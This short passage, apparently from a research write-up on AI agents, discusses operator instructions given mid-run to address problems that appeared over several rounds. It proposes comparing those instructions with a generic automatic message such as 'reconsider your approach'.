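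Some help can't go into the prompt, because nobody knows in advance that the agent will need it. The three instructions in the split run addressed problems that had appeared over five rounds. For this kind of help, the useful comparison is between instructions from an operator who reads the run and a standard message sent at the same moment, such as "reconsider your approach". If the standard message worked just as well, a scaffold could send it automatically.
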